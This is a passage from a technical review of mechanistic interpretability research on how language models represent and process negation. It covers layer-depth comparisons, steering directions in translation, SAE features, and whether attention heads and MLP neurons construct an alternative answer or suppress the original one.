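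Switching off random heads had little effect, so the selected heads seem to matter for these predictions, but the results don't establish that those heads carry the negation. All the interventions were at the last token before the target. In a prompt ending in "cannot", that token is the cue itself, so the study can't show how information gets from the cue to a later position.

### Comparing depth across models

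The models have different numbers of layers, so the same layer number can refer to different stages of processing. The table therefore divides each layer number by the model's total. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, which can change the result by 2 or 3 percentage points.

| Model (number of layers) | Finding | Layer | Depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (32) | "Not" is decodable at the negated phrase | 4 | 13 |
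| Gemma 3-12B (48) | Relation words take up "not" | 8–11 | 17–23 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (32) | Blocking attention lowers negative accuracy | about 14 | 44 |
| Gemma 3-12B (48) | Relation words affect the final position | 22–25 | 46–52 |
| Llama 3.1-8B (32) | Subtracting the shared shift has most effect | 13 | 41 |
| Gemma 3-4B (34) | Subtracting the shared shift has most effect | 18 | 53 |
| Gemma 3-12B (48) | Subtracting the shared shift has most effect | 25 | 52 |

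Information from the negation cue reaches the positions of nearby words in roughly the first quarter of the network, and the final position at around 40 to 55 per cent of the depth. The two results for Llama's middle layers are particularly useful because they come from different teams using different prompts and methods. Zhou and colleagues blocked attention in the base model, while Yoon and colleagues subtracted a direction in an instruction-tuned version. Both found the strongest effect around layer 13 or 14.

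The two teams disagree somewhat about which words carry the negation. Zhou and colleagues decoded it at the negated category, such as "amphibian", while Yoon and colleagues found the largest effect through relation words such as "the capital of". This may be because these words come directly after "not" in their respective prompts. Zhou and colleagues' layer-4 result also shows only where the information is present, while Yoon and colleagues' result shows where changing it affects the answer.

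*Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, by Tariq, Cong and colleagues, also places negation early in a larger model, Gemma 2-27B. It identifies a small set of SAE features at layer 10 of 46, about 22 per cent of the way through, as the causal locus of negation. Their prompts used invented words to prevent the model from relying on stored facts. They report that ablating features in early layers weakened later representations by about 40 per cent.

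The heads in GPT-2 Small are at 33 to 50 per cent of its depth, which seems to match the middle layers of the larger models, but this is weak support because of the problems with the score. An earlier study of CLIP's 12-layer text encoder, *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024), found that only a few heads attended selectively to the negation cue. The cue's effect reached the last position mainly from layer 8 onwards, later than in the language models.

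## Do "not", "never" and "un-" share one internal signal?

A model could respond separately to each negation cue, and to verbs with a similar effect such as "fail", or it could turn them all into one signal that marks the clause as negated.

If "not", "never" and "un-" share one signal, the same direction or SAE feature should be active for all of them. Adding it to the model's activations on an affirmative sentence should negate the output, whichever cue appeared in the sentences used to find it. It should also stay inactive when "not" doesn't deny the clause, as in "She not only sings but dances". This last test is needed because a detector for a list of negative words could pass the first two.

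Features that respond to more than single words need checking too. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tested supposed reasoning features by injecting tokens into text. On one dataset, 54 per cent of the features in Gemma 2-9B depended on context rather than particular tokens. The study used a language model to search for other explanations of 40 such features, and none met the criteria for genuine reasoning.

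### Adding and removing "not" in translation

Nguyen and colleagues looked for a shared signal across languages that mark negation differently. English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, Vietnamese puts "không" before the verb, and Chinese uses 不. The team studied six open models and had GPT-5.4-mini write 350 sentence pairs in each language, such as "She is at the store" and "She is not at the store".

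They used 150 pairs per language to compute d, the average difference between negated and affirmative activations, much as Yoon and colleagues did at the final position. While the model translated a new sentence, they added α times d to the activation at every token of that sentence. A positive α should add a negation to the translation, and a negative α should remove one. They tried magnitudes of 2, 4 and 6 for α. They used English sentences to choose the layer and token from which to take d, and the negated verb was the best token in all six models. The best layer was about 29 to 35 per cent of the way through Gemma 3-4B, Gemma 3-12B and Llama 3.1, before the middle layers where negation affects the final position.

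A translation counted as a success if it had the intended polarity, was in the right language, wasn't garbled and otherwise kept its content. Sentences that the model mistranslated without any intervention didn't count. The table shows the percentage of successes on 100 test pairs per language, with additions first and removals second. Each direction comes from the same language as the test sentences.

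| Model | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-1B | 87 / 77 | 65 / 82 | 82 / 99 | 85 / 96 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 98 / 88 | 83 / 96 | 92 / 94 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemma 3-12B | 99 / 95 | 93 / 97 | 84 / 100 | 98 / 97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91 / 93 | 78 / 96 | 60 / 98 | 97 / 96 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 95 / 98 | 99 / 95 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 95 / 91 | 86 / 74 | 87 / 95 | 95 / 96 |

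Random directions of the same length typically added no negations and removed at most 8 per cent of them. Disturbing a model at random can evidently make it drop a "not", but this effect explains only a small part of the results.

The directions also worked across languages. The English direction added negations in 48 to 100 per cent of cases and removed them in 77 to 99 per cent, depending on the model and language. Transfer was weaker for some pairs, such as French to English in Llama, where the French direction removed only 43 per cent of English negations. The direction hardly changed when the model translated into a different language, so it isn't just an instruction to write a particular word such as "không".

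Nguyen and colleagues then tested the English direction in three of the models on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. It succeeded in at least 85 per cent of cases in every language. They also tried 216 longer sentences adapted from FLORES-200, a translation benchmark. The direction still worked well in Gemma 3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, but in Llama its success rate for adding negations fell to between 58 and 86 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra judged these translations, and human checkers rejected about 6 per cent of the successes it reported for Gemma 3-4B.

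The Chinese sentences in this set use either 不 or 没有, depending on the verb and its aspect. The English direction removed 98 to 99 per cent of their negations in Gemma 3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, so it must have worked for both markers unless one of them is very rare. The paper doesn't give separate rates for the two markers.

Directions from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82. These figures exclude one unusually large component of the activations in each Gemma model. In Gemma 3-12B, including that component raised the average similarity from 0.67 to 0.97, although removing it barely affected the translations. Yoon and colleagues don't describe correcting for such a component, so it may have inflated the similarity they found for the shared shift in the same model.

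Subtracting d once would, on average, return the activation at the verb to its affirmative value, but Nguyen and colleagues subtracted two to six times as much, and did so at every token. Interventions this large show that the direction can control whether a translation is negated, but they don't rule out that a model also uses other information when it processes "not" normally.

Translation is also an easier task than rejecting a familiar answer, since the model only has to carry the negation from one sentence to another. The same six models kept the polarity of at least 93 per cent of the FLORES sentences without intervention. Four of them were also evaluated on Yoon and colleagues' test, where they often repeated the original answer. A shared signal for negation is evidently not enough to make a model reject that answer.

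### What the features respond to

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a single SAE feature could have the same effect. They ranked features by how much more active they were at negated English verbs than at affirmative ones. They steered with the top ten features at each layer, kept the layers where this worked, and tried those features one at a time. Only a small fraction had a strong effect. The table shows the best feature from each model, chosen using only English data, and its range of success rates across the four main languages.

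| Model | Layer | Mainly active on | Additions (%) | Removals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 4 | negation cues | 91–97 | 91–96 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10 | cues and later words | 93–99 | 94–98 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 13 | words in negated sentences | 72–90 | 57–92 |

Gemma's feature is close to a word detector. In 150 negated English sentences, it was active on "not" 132 times and on "cannot" 18 times. It was also active on "không" and "pas" in all 150 of the Vietnamese and French sentences. The feature generalises across these words, but that doesn't require any representation of how they affect a sentence. It was also wrongly active 41 times on 很 ("very") in affirmative Chinese sentences, where 很 occupies the place that 不 would take.

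Llama's feature looks more like a signal for a negated clause because it is often active on later words and the full stop. But each of these sentences has only one clause, so the feature might respond to anything after "not", even words the negation doesn't apply to. Because none of the affirmative sentences contained a negation cue, the experiment couldn't show how any of the three features would respond to "not only".

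### Invented words with "un-"

Tariq and colleagues come closest to testing different English cues against each other. They report in their abstract that the features they found at layer 10 of Gemma 2-27B are active for "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". They conclude that these features are general operators rather than detectors for particular words. The list is impressive because "fail" is an ordinary verb and "un-" is a prefix.

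The invented words in the prompts matter most for "un-". A model may have learned "happy" and "unhappy" as two separate words, but it can't have learned a meaning for an invented word such as "undaxed". But the prefix may be easier to detect in an invented word, because a tokeniser can store a common word like "unhappy" as one token but has to split an unfamiliar one, possibly leaving "un" as a separate token. Features that respond to "un-" in invented words may therefore not respond to "unhappy".

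A general negation feature should also ignore prefixes that don't negate. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) tests whether models can identify negation in a word, and its materials could be used to check this. They include invented words such as "vibble" and "drok", and affixes with no negative meaning, such as "auto-" and "-ful". The feature should respond to "unvibble" but not to "autovibble" or "uncle", where "un" isn't a prefix.

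According to the abstract, Tariq and colleagues also used the layer-10 features to invert the model's "logical state". This would be strong evidence that the features play a causal role, but the abstract doesn't report what output changed, how often, or whether altering random features had a similar effect. Ablating early features weakened later representations, which shows that the later ones partly depend on the earlier ones, but not that the same pathway handles all four forms.

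GPT-2 Small scored close to chance on the synthetic logic tasks, and its answers depended on which words were present but little on how they were arranged. Gemma 2-27B is more than 200 times as large, but the two models also differ in age and training, so this comparison can't show that size made the difference.

It also shows why a feature's name is weak evidence. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues SAE features, labels one in GPT-2 Small "phrases indicating negation or contradiction", even though that model fails simple tests of logic. Language models write these labels, and two labels for the same feature can disagree. For one feature at layer 10 of Gemma 2-27B, Neuronpedia gives both "negation and punctuation" and a description about common words such as "a", "it" and "is". Nothing connects this feature to the ones that Tariq and colleagues found.

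### The same question with four cues

Yoon and colleagues report that the choice of negation cue, such as "never" or "by no means", can decide whether a model succeeds. On 150 of 400 factual questions, Gemma 3-12B succeeded with some cues and failed with others. The paper doesn't report how often models changed their answers for each cue.

An attention head in layer 31 helps retrieve the original answer. On those 150 questions, it gave 16.2 per cent of its attention to words such as "Spain" when the model repeated its answer, but 8.5 per cent when the model changed it. Different cues may therefore affect the same head to different degrees. The comparison doesn't show which cues have a stronger effect, and other effects of the wording could have changed the head's attention.

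The shared shift at the final position is an average over all the forms, so its consistency suggests they have similar effects. But "not" and "n't", which are nearly the same cue, together make up more than half of the benchmark. "Never" is much rarer because GPT-5.6 Luna rejected so many questions containing it. If each form supplied a quarter of the original pairs, at most about 13,600 pairs with "never" remained, or 13 per cent of the benchmark. Finding a separate direction for each form and testing it on the other forms would give a clearer answer.

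The signals for "never" and "not" might overlap without being identical. Even if both words activated the same negation feature, a model would have to represent the reference to time in "never" separately.

### Antonyms, scope and double negation

The translation experiments provide some evidence that the negation direction can also affect negation expressed through antonyms and prefixes. Across the six models, Nguyen and colleagues found 44 translations of negated Chinese sentences that used words such as "unwilling", "dissatisfied" or "rarely" instead of "not". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 30 of them (68 per cent), for example by changing "unclear" to "clear".

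However, the Chinese originals all contained an explicit 不, so the models never had to recognise a negation from an antonym or a prefix. Nguyen and colleagues leave inputs with "un-", "fail" and "lack" for future work. Their experiments also don't show whether the model treats "short" as "not tall". These differ in meaning, since a person of average height is not tall but isn't short either.

There is even less evidence about scope, the part of a sentence to which a negation applies. "Not all birds fly" and "No birds fly" both contain a negation cue, but only the first is true. Nguyen and colleagues avoided ambiguous cases by using single-clause sentences in their main dataset and judging only the main clause in the FLORES sentences. Yoon and colleagues likewise removed questions in which the negation seemed to apply to only part of the original meaning. These choices made their results easier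 to interpret but left open whether the shared signal differs with scope.

None of the three teams reports a test of double negation inside the network. Such a test could distinguish a signal that marks the presence of a negation in a clause from one that tracks whether the clause is denied overall. If each "not" added d to an activation, two would add 2d and move it further from the affirmative than one would. In "It is not true that she is not at home", the second negation should instead cancel the first.

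The steering results hint that adding d makes a sentence negative rather than reversing its polarity. Adding d at two or four times its normal size usually produced a negated translation, with no sign that an even number of additions cancelled out. But Nguyen and colleagues added d only to affirmative sentences. Adding it to a sentence that already contains "not" would show whether the model keeps the negation, removes it or writes a second one.

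## How do attention heads and MLP neurons produce a different answer?

Information about "not" reaches the final position about halfway through the network, and the later layers then have to turn it into a different word. Zhou and colleagues found evidence of both suppression and construction in Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and concluded that construction matters more. Yoon and colleagues describe something closer to suppression in Gemma 3-12B. They also describe a push towards a default answer, which depends little on which answer the model has to exclude.

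### Lowering "frog" or raising "dog"

In the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the negated concept Y is "amphibian". Suppression lowers the scores of words related to Y, while construction forms a vector for "not Y" and raises the scores of words that fit it. The table shows the difference with invented logits.

| Word | Before "not" has any effect | After suppression | After construction |
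|---|---|---|---|
| frog | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| dog | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Construction and suppression both put "dog" one point ahead of "frog", so comparing only these two words can't distinguish the processes. Comparing "dog" with an unrelated word such as "Tuesday" can, because only construction raises "dog" relative to that word. Construction also requires an intermediate vector that changes with Y and favours words that fit "not Y", while suppression only requires something that lowers words related to Y.

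Earlier research on attention heads offers some support for each hypothesis. Wang and colleagues (2023), McDougall and colleagues (2024), Yan and Jia (2025), and Elhelo and Geva (2025) all found heads that lower the scores of the tokens they attend to. Such a head could handle negation by attending to "amphibian" when "not" comes before it. Elhelo and Geva also found heads that map words to their antonyms, which could supply part of a constructed "not Y", at least for words that have an antonym. Geva and colleagues (2021) suggested that models favour promoting words over suppressing them.

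### From "not gas" to "solid"

Zhou and colleagues had already shown, by blocking attention and by path patching, that attention layers around layer 14 help Llama 3.1 prefer correct answers. To find out what these layers contribute, they applied the logit lens to the attention outputs at the final position. The outputs promoted "solid" when the prompt negated "gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". When the prompt negated "Europe", the lowest-scoring words included "Europeans" and "european", which suggests that the outputs also suppress the negated concept.

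To count such cases across the dataset, they took the ten highest-scoring tokens from each of layers 10 to 18 for each negated prompt and asked a language model, gpt-oss-120b, which were related to "not Y". It found at least one in more than 80 per cent of the prompts. The same procedure with the lowest-scoring tokens found words related to Y in more than 30 per cent. Both counts peaked at layer 14, and Mistral-7B showed a similar trend.

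The peak is useful evidence because it falls in the layers that mattered when Zhou and colleagues intervened. The difference between 80 and 30 per cent is much weaker evidence that construction plays the larger role, because the test is easy to pass by accident. Each prompt offers 90 chances of a match. If every token had an independent 2 per cent chance of matching by accident, about 84 per cent of the prompts would have at least one match. A 0.4 per cent chance would be enough to produce the 30 per cent figure. The calculation is only a rough illustration, since neighbouring layers often promote the same words and the chances aren't really independent.

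Zhou and colleagues report this count only for the negated prompts. The same count on the original prompts would help as a control, because an antonym head might promote "solid" whenever it attends to "gas", with or without a negation. The count would still include "solid" as a sign of construction.

The two searches also differ in how many words could match. "Not in Europe" fits places on every other continent, far more than "in Europe" does. The judge could accept antonyms, incompatible properties and anything that strongly implies "not Y". It was instructed to leave out doubtful matches, but the instructions included a worked example in which "Remaining" matched "not biodegradable" because it could relate to not decomposing. Counting matching words also doesn't show how large their effects are. Lowering "frog" a great deal could matter more than raising several other animals slightly.

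### From "solid" to "metal"

To find out how later layers use these attention outputs, Zhou and colleagues scored each component of Llama 3.1 by how far it favours the right answer over the original one:

C(x, P) = LN(x) · (u_right − u_original)

x is the component's output on prompt P, LN is the model's final rescaling, and each u is the vector that the unembedding matrix uses to score a word. They compared a component's score on the negated prompt with its score on the original prompt, and with its score on the negated prompt when they blocked attention. MLP layers roughly 17 to 25 stood out in both comparisons.

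SAEs and the logit lens show which words the features in these layers promote. For "not gases at room temperature", a feature in layer 22 promotes "metal", "silver" and "metallic". Another, for "not biodegradable", promotes "plastic", "trash" and "litter". For a list of operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promotes "Windows" and ".exe". In these cases the attention layers seem to supply a general idea such as "solid", which the MLP layers turn into possible answers.

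The examples are striking, but Zhou and colleagues found interpretable features for fewer than half of the prompts they inspected. They also selected features that raise the right answer relative to the original one, which makes words like the right answer more likely to appear. Features that only lower the original answer could also have ranked highly, yet the words that the selected features demote were mostly uninterpretable, which is some evidence for construction. But Zhou and colleagues don't report switching the features off, so it isn't clear how much the answers depend on them.

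It is also unclear where the model combines "not" with "gas". Adding the two vectors isn't enough, because a head with fixed attention weights would contribute roughly the same vector for "not" whatever the noun. Either an MLP layer must already have combined the words, or "not" must change what the heads attend to. The experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Less support for "Madrid"

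Yoon and colleagues studied how components in later layers respond to the negation signal, the shared shift at the final position. They chose cases in which Gemma 3-12B had successfully changed its answer, and examined the layers after layer 24. They ranked attention heads by how much negation changed their attention weights. For MLP neurons, they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of restoring a neuron's original activation without rerunning the model for every neuron:

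score = (m_negated − m_original) × ∂g/∂m

Here m is the neuron's activation, and g is the log-probability of the alternative answer minus that of the original answer. The derivative measures how quickly this gap changes with the activation. A positive score means the neuron's change under negation favours the alternative.

The top 1 per cent of neurons accounted for 39.7 per cent of the total positive score, and the top 10 per cent for 75.5 per cent. But 1 per cent is still 3,533 neurons, and the top neurons differ between types of question. When Yoon and colleagues chose the top 256 neurons separately for each relation, such as capitals, each set overlapped with the overall top 256 by only 21.5 per cent on average.

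From the logit lens and interventions, they inferred three roles. Some heads retrieve the original answer, but less so under negation. In successful cases, head 13 in layer 31 reduced its attention to words such as "Spain" from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent. *How Language Models Compute Negation* also finds that later layers of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 move away from the original answer, notably by attending less to the subject, which suggests the finding isn't specific to one team's prompts or one model family.

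The head in layer 31 suppresses "Madrid" by giving it less support, unlike a head that attends to "Madrid" and lowers its score. Its contribution is small. When Yoon and colleagues restored the information it normally takes from words such as "Spain", the original answer became only about 14 per cent more likely.

Other heads support the answer category. For a question about an object's colour, head 3 in layer 26 promoted "color", "colour" and "pigment". Yoon and colleagues say that these heads strengthen the category without choosing a particular answer, but their results for head 8 in layer 25 fit this description less well. It supported suitable candidates slightly less with negation than without it (0.069 compared with 0.081 on their logit-lens measure). Removing its output made the original answer about 4.3 times as likely and the alternative 39 per cent less likely. If the head only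 supported cities in general, removing it should have made both "Madrid" and "Paris" less likely, so it evidently also suppresses the original answer.

The third role belongs to MLP neurons. Yoon and colleagues found that these promote particular candidates within the category, such as "Paris" among cities.

### Restoring the original activations

Yoon and colleagues tested the combined effect of these components by running the negated prompts with selected activations from the original prompts. The table shows average results for 1,540 held-out pairs. The middle columns give changes in log-probability. A gap shift of 100 per cent would restore the gap to its value for the original prompt. The random controls use the same number of components from the same layers.

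| What they restored | Original answer | Alternative answer | Gap shift (%) | Random control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | +3.44 | −2.34 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| 256 neurons | +4.05 | −2.47 | 24.7 | 0.1 |
| Both | +4.94 | −4.55 | 35.2 | 2.2 |

Restoring both groups brought back the original answer in 56.3 per cent of cases. The selected components therefore have a substantial effect, although almost two thirds of the gap remained. In Gemma 3-4B, restoring both groups produced a similar shift of 36.5 per cent, but restoring random components produced a shift of 12.0 per cent.

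In a follow-up, Yoon and colleagues connected these components to the negation signal. On 612 pairs of factual prompts, removing the signal from Gemma 3-12B restored the original answer in 56.6 per cent of cases. When the researchers then gave the selected heads and neurons their usual activations under negation, the figure fell to 17.4 per cent, so much of the signal's effect in this model seems to pass through them. The same step reduced the figure from 21.3 to 13.6 per cent in Llama 3.1-8B and from 11.1 to 2.6 per cent in Qwen3.5-9B, where removing the signal had less effect.

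The table doesn't establish that the components raise the alternative answer as well as lower the original one, although it appears to. Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one answer makes the others less likely even if their logits stay the same. Suppose that restoring some activations raises "Madrid" from 2 to 90 per cent and affects no other logit. The log-probability of "Madrid" rises by 3.8, and that of every other answer falls by 2.3, because together they now share 10 per cent instead of 98. These changes look much like those in the first two rows. But the averages combine many different cases, so they don't show that the components only suppress the original answer either.

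Yoon and colleagues also doubled the changes that negation causes in the 256 neurons. This lowered the original answer's log-probability by 8.26 and the alternative's by 1.06. If the neurons mainly promoted the alternative, its log-probability should have risen. The researchers acknowledge that the doubling works mainly by suppressing the original answer.

Comparisons with other candidates give better evidence of promotion. Restoring the neurons' original activations weakened the model's preference for its chosen alternative over other answers in the category, and amplifying the neurons' changes strengthened it. Lowering the score of "Madrid" alone couldn't have this effect, because it doesn't change whether "Paris" beats "Rome". Yoon and colleagues don't report the size of the effect. They also found that the neurons tended to favour similar candidates even when the original answers differed.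 This suggests that "Paris" rises because the model favours it among cities, not because the model used "Madrid" to work out which cities remain.

### Separating the category from the choice

When negation changes a model's answer, the new answer is usually still of the right kind. Yoon and colleagues used DAS to check whether models internally separate the kind of answer from the choice among answers of that kind.

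The subspace for the choice among cities was trained on pairs of prompts such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is the capital of France?", so that swapping it from the France prompt into the Spain prompt would make "Paris" more likely. The subspace for the category was trained on pairs of prompts from different categories, such as a city and a sport, so that the swap would favour sample answers from the new category rather than the other prompt's particular answer.

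Each subspace had four dimensions. In Gemma 3-12B, swaps in the choice subspaces moved the preference between two answers by 32 to 38 per cent of the original difference, depending on the category. Swaps in random subspaces moved it by at most 0.2 per cent. Swaps in the category subspace moved the category scores by 74.3 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval was wide, from 32.5 to 104.2. When both prompts belonged to the same category, swaps in the category subspace moved the preference between their answers by only 4.6 per cent. The two kinds of subspace therefore have largely different effects, but the percentages use different denominators, so they don't measure how cleanly the subspaces separate.

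Yoon and colleagues learned both kinds of subspace from prompts without negation, then used them to compare original and negated prompts. Negation barely changed a prompt's position in the category subspace but shifted it in the choice subspaces. Within each category, the shifts tended to be in the same direction, even when the original answers differed. That direction favoured the answer the model gave most often under negation.

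This fits the idea that the model keeps "city" while shifting its preference from "Madrid" to a favourite. Yoon and colleagues caution that a small movement in the category subspace doesn't alone show that the subspace still affects the answer under negation. The validated category subspace is at layer 27 and the choice subspaces are at layers 38 to 44, and this difference in depth could account for part of the contrast. A subspace learned from prompts without negation may also miss a vector for "not Madrid" that those prompts never produce. The DAS results therefore support Yoon and colleagues' account but don't rule out construction.

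### Do people use the original answer?

Yoon and colleagues contrast their models with people, who on some accounts first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. But one of the studies they cite, *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004), distinguishes two ways of understanding a negation. In the schema-plus-tag model, a person who hears "Tom is not guilty" thinks of guilt and tags it as negated. In the fusion model, the person turns the whole phrase into something like "Tom is innocent".

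In one experiment, 51 students read Hebrew descriptions such as "Tom is not a tidy person", then judged whether a sentence about the person's behaviour, such as "Tom's clothes are neatly folded", fitted the description. If people think of tidiness first, they should process tidy behaviour more easily, even though it contradicts the description. Mayo and colleagues found that the results depended on whether people had a ready concept for the opposite. When they didn't, the negation made associations with the negated idea easier to process, as the schema-plus-tag model predicts. A phrase such as "not romantic" may therefore bring flowers and love letters to mind.

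The fusion model resembles construction, and the clearest examples from Zhou and colleagues also have a word that is close to an opposite, such as "solid" for "gas" and "inland" for "near the ocean". There is no such word for "not the capital of Spain". Zhou and colleagues don't report separate counts for phrases with and without such a word, so it isn't known whether their results depend on having one too.

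They cite other human studies in support of construction, but some of these fit suppression at least as well. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) had 78 people read phrases such as "really not good" one word at a time and use a mouse to mark the meaning on a scale from "bad" to "good". After a negated adjective appeared, the cursor moved towards the adjective's own side between 450 and 580 milliseconds, then towards the opposite side from 700 milliseconds. It ended closer to the middle than it did for the opposite adjective, so "not good" did not mean quite the same as "bad". A second group of 55 people showed the same general pattern.

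Zuanazzi and colleagues also recorded the brain's magnetic fields. Within 600 milliseconds, they could still decode negated adjectives better than chance, though less accurately than affirmative ones. They concluded that negation weakens the adjective's representation without turning it into its opposite, which they describe as a possible suppression mechanism. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, also emphasise that people's interpretations moved towards the opposite meaning but never reached it exactly.

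Zhou and colleagues also cite Papeo and colleagues (2016) for construction. That study measured the excitability of the motor cortex while people processed action verbs, and found that it differed between affirmative and negated sentences as early as 250 milliseconds after the verb. This is evidence against a late second step, but either construction or suppression could produce an early difference. According to Vitale, Hernández-Sauret and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the impact of sentential negation on inhibitory motor networks*, the embodied approach to language suggests that negation makes the action concept less active, which sounds more like suppression.

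The human evidence therefore doesn't support a simple contrast in which people use the original meaning to work out what to exclude and models merely suppress it. Much of that evidence also concerns adjectives on a scale, where "not hot" can mean "lukewarm", but "amphibian" and "Madrid" have no obvious middle ground.

### When the prompt doesn't name the excluded answer

According to Zhou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in three steps. Early attention heads bring information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". Around layer 14, other heads bring a vector to the final position that favours words such as "mammal" and slightly suppresses words related to amphibians. Later MLP layers then make suitable answers, such as "dog", more likely. If the prompt excluded mammals instead, a different vector should favour different animals.

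To answer "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model has to recall the answer it must exclude. In Yoon and colleagues' account, this doesn't require a vector for "not Madrid". Suppose, with invented numbers, that without "not" the retrieval heads add 6 points to "Madrid", the category heads add 3 to every city, and the neurons add 1 to "Paris". "Madrid" wins by 9 points to 4. With "not", the retrieval heads add only 1 point to "Madrid", the category heads add 4 to every city, and the neurons add 3 to "Paris", so "Paris" wins by 7 points to 5. If the question is about France, the same changes give "Paris" 8 points and "Madrid" only 4. The model then wrongly answers "Paris", because no step checks whether the highest-scoring answer is the one to exclude.

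The accounts probably differ partly because they are based on different tasks. Only an article separates "amphibian" from "not" in the prompt, so early layers can combine the two. "Madrid" isn't in the prompt. In Gemma 3-12B, the effect of "Spain" on the final position peaks later than that of the relation words. By then, reducing the retrieval of "Madrid" may be easier than building a representation of every other city. This timing doesn't rule out construction, because the model could recall "Madrid" earlier, at the position of "Spain", and combine it with the negation there.

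The two teams also disagree about the mechanism. If Zhou and colleagues are right, the promoted words should depend on what the prompt excludes, but Yoon and colleagues found that they depend mostly on the category. The teams used different models and measures, so we can't tell from the existing results whether the difference in task alone explains the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues present their work as a closer look at both suppression and construction. Their intervention results are stronger evidence for reduced support of a recalled answer than the word counts are for the dominance of construction.

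Researchers could separate differences in task from differences in mechanism by testing one model and varying only whether the prompt names the excluded item. "A city that is not Madrid is" and "A city that is not the capital of Spain is" exclude the same answer, but only the second requires the model to recall Madrid. The animal prompt could likewise exclude either "an amphibian" or "a member of the same class as frogs". Researchers should also vary the excluded item within each category, so that an answer the model tends to give, such as "Paris", is sometimes wrong.

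For each prompt, the researchers would restore the activations of selected heads and neurons and record the logits of excluded words, several acceptable answers and unrelated words such as "Tuesday". They would use logits because probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one word's probability raises others. If the components construct the answer, they should raise acceptable answers relative to "Tuesday", and which answers rise should depend on the excluded item. If they suppress the excluded words, they should mainly lower those words' logits. If they merely promote favourites, the same answers should rise whatever the prompt excludes. If the result changed from construction to suppression when the model had to recall the excluded item, the task would explain much of the disagreement.

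Tariq and colleagues' use of invented words suggests a way to also exclude stored antonyms. Researchers could tell a model that every object in a box is a "dax", a "wug" or a "fep", then ask it for one that is not a "dax". An antonym head could not have learned in training that "wug" is an opposite of "dax". If the middle layers still raised "wug" and "fep" relative to unrelated words, and by more than in the original prompt, they would have to be using the negation together with the categories in the text.

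## Why does the original answer often win anyway?

Zhou and colleagues found that the original answer outscored the alternative on about half of their negated prompts, even though "not" nearly always moved the scores in the right direction. They attribute this to later attention heads that promote words associated with the negated phrase. Yoon and colleagues found that when a model repeats its original answer, the changes that normally produce a new answer still occur but are too small.

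### Moving the scores without changing the winner

Zhou and colleagues compared one original answer with one alternative for each of their 648 prompt pairs. Let D(P) be the logit of the alternative minus the logit of the original answer on prompt P. Their three measures are then

positive accuracy = share of pairs with D(original prompt) < 0

negative accuracy = share of pairs with D(negated prompt) > 0

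sensitivity = share of pairs with D(negated prompt) > D(original prompt)

Suppose a model gives "frog" a logit of 10 and "dog" a logit of 4 when the prompt asks for an amphibian, but 8 and 7 when it asks for an animal that is not an amphibian. D rises from −6 to −1, so the pair counts towards positive accuracy and sensitivity, but not negative accuracy, because "frog" still has the higher logit.

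Real models often behave this way. Across six open models, positive accuracy was 92 to 97 per cent and sensitivity was 95 to 98 per cent, but negative accuracy was only 45 to 58 per cent. Llama 3.1 had a sensitivity of 97.4 per cent and a negative accuracy of 50.5 per cent, so in at least 47 per cent of its pairs "not" moved the scores in the right direction without making the alternative win. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers, with negative accuracies of 53 to 64 per cent and sensitivities of at least 97 per cent.

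Sensitivity is a weak test, though. A rise in D from −6 to −5.9 counts as much as a rise from −6 to 6. Since "frog" leads on nearly all the original prompts, anything that makes the model less certain will also tend to reduce that lead. The negated prompts also replace "indeed" with "not", so part of the shift could come from losing the emphasis on "amphibian".

To check that the shift wasn't random, Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with arbitrary tokens and repeated the measurement 500 times. The real answers shifted significantly more on average. But this check can't rule out a general loss of certainty, whose effect would tend to cancel out across arbitrary pairs because neither token is consistently the favourite. Replacing "not" with a word such as "reportedly" would be a more direct control.

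### Blocking attention in the later layers

A negative accuracy near 50 per cent could mean that the models were guessing, or that something was pushing them towards the original answer. Zhou and colleagues had already found that blocking attention around layer 17 of Llama 3.1 improved its answers to negated prompts. They then looked for such a push by blocking attention at the final position from a chosen layer to the end of the network.

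This method is called attention sinking, after the tendency of attention heads to put their weight on the first token when they have no relevant information to move. As before, the final position could attend only to itself and the first token, so it could no longer get information from "amphibian" or "not" in the blocked layers. The MLP layers still processed the information that had arrived earlier.

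Zhou and colleagues tried every starting layer and reported the best result for each model. The table gives negative accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Normal | With late attention blocked | First blocked layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
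| OLMo 2 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

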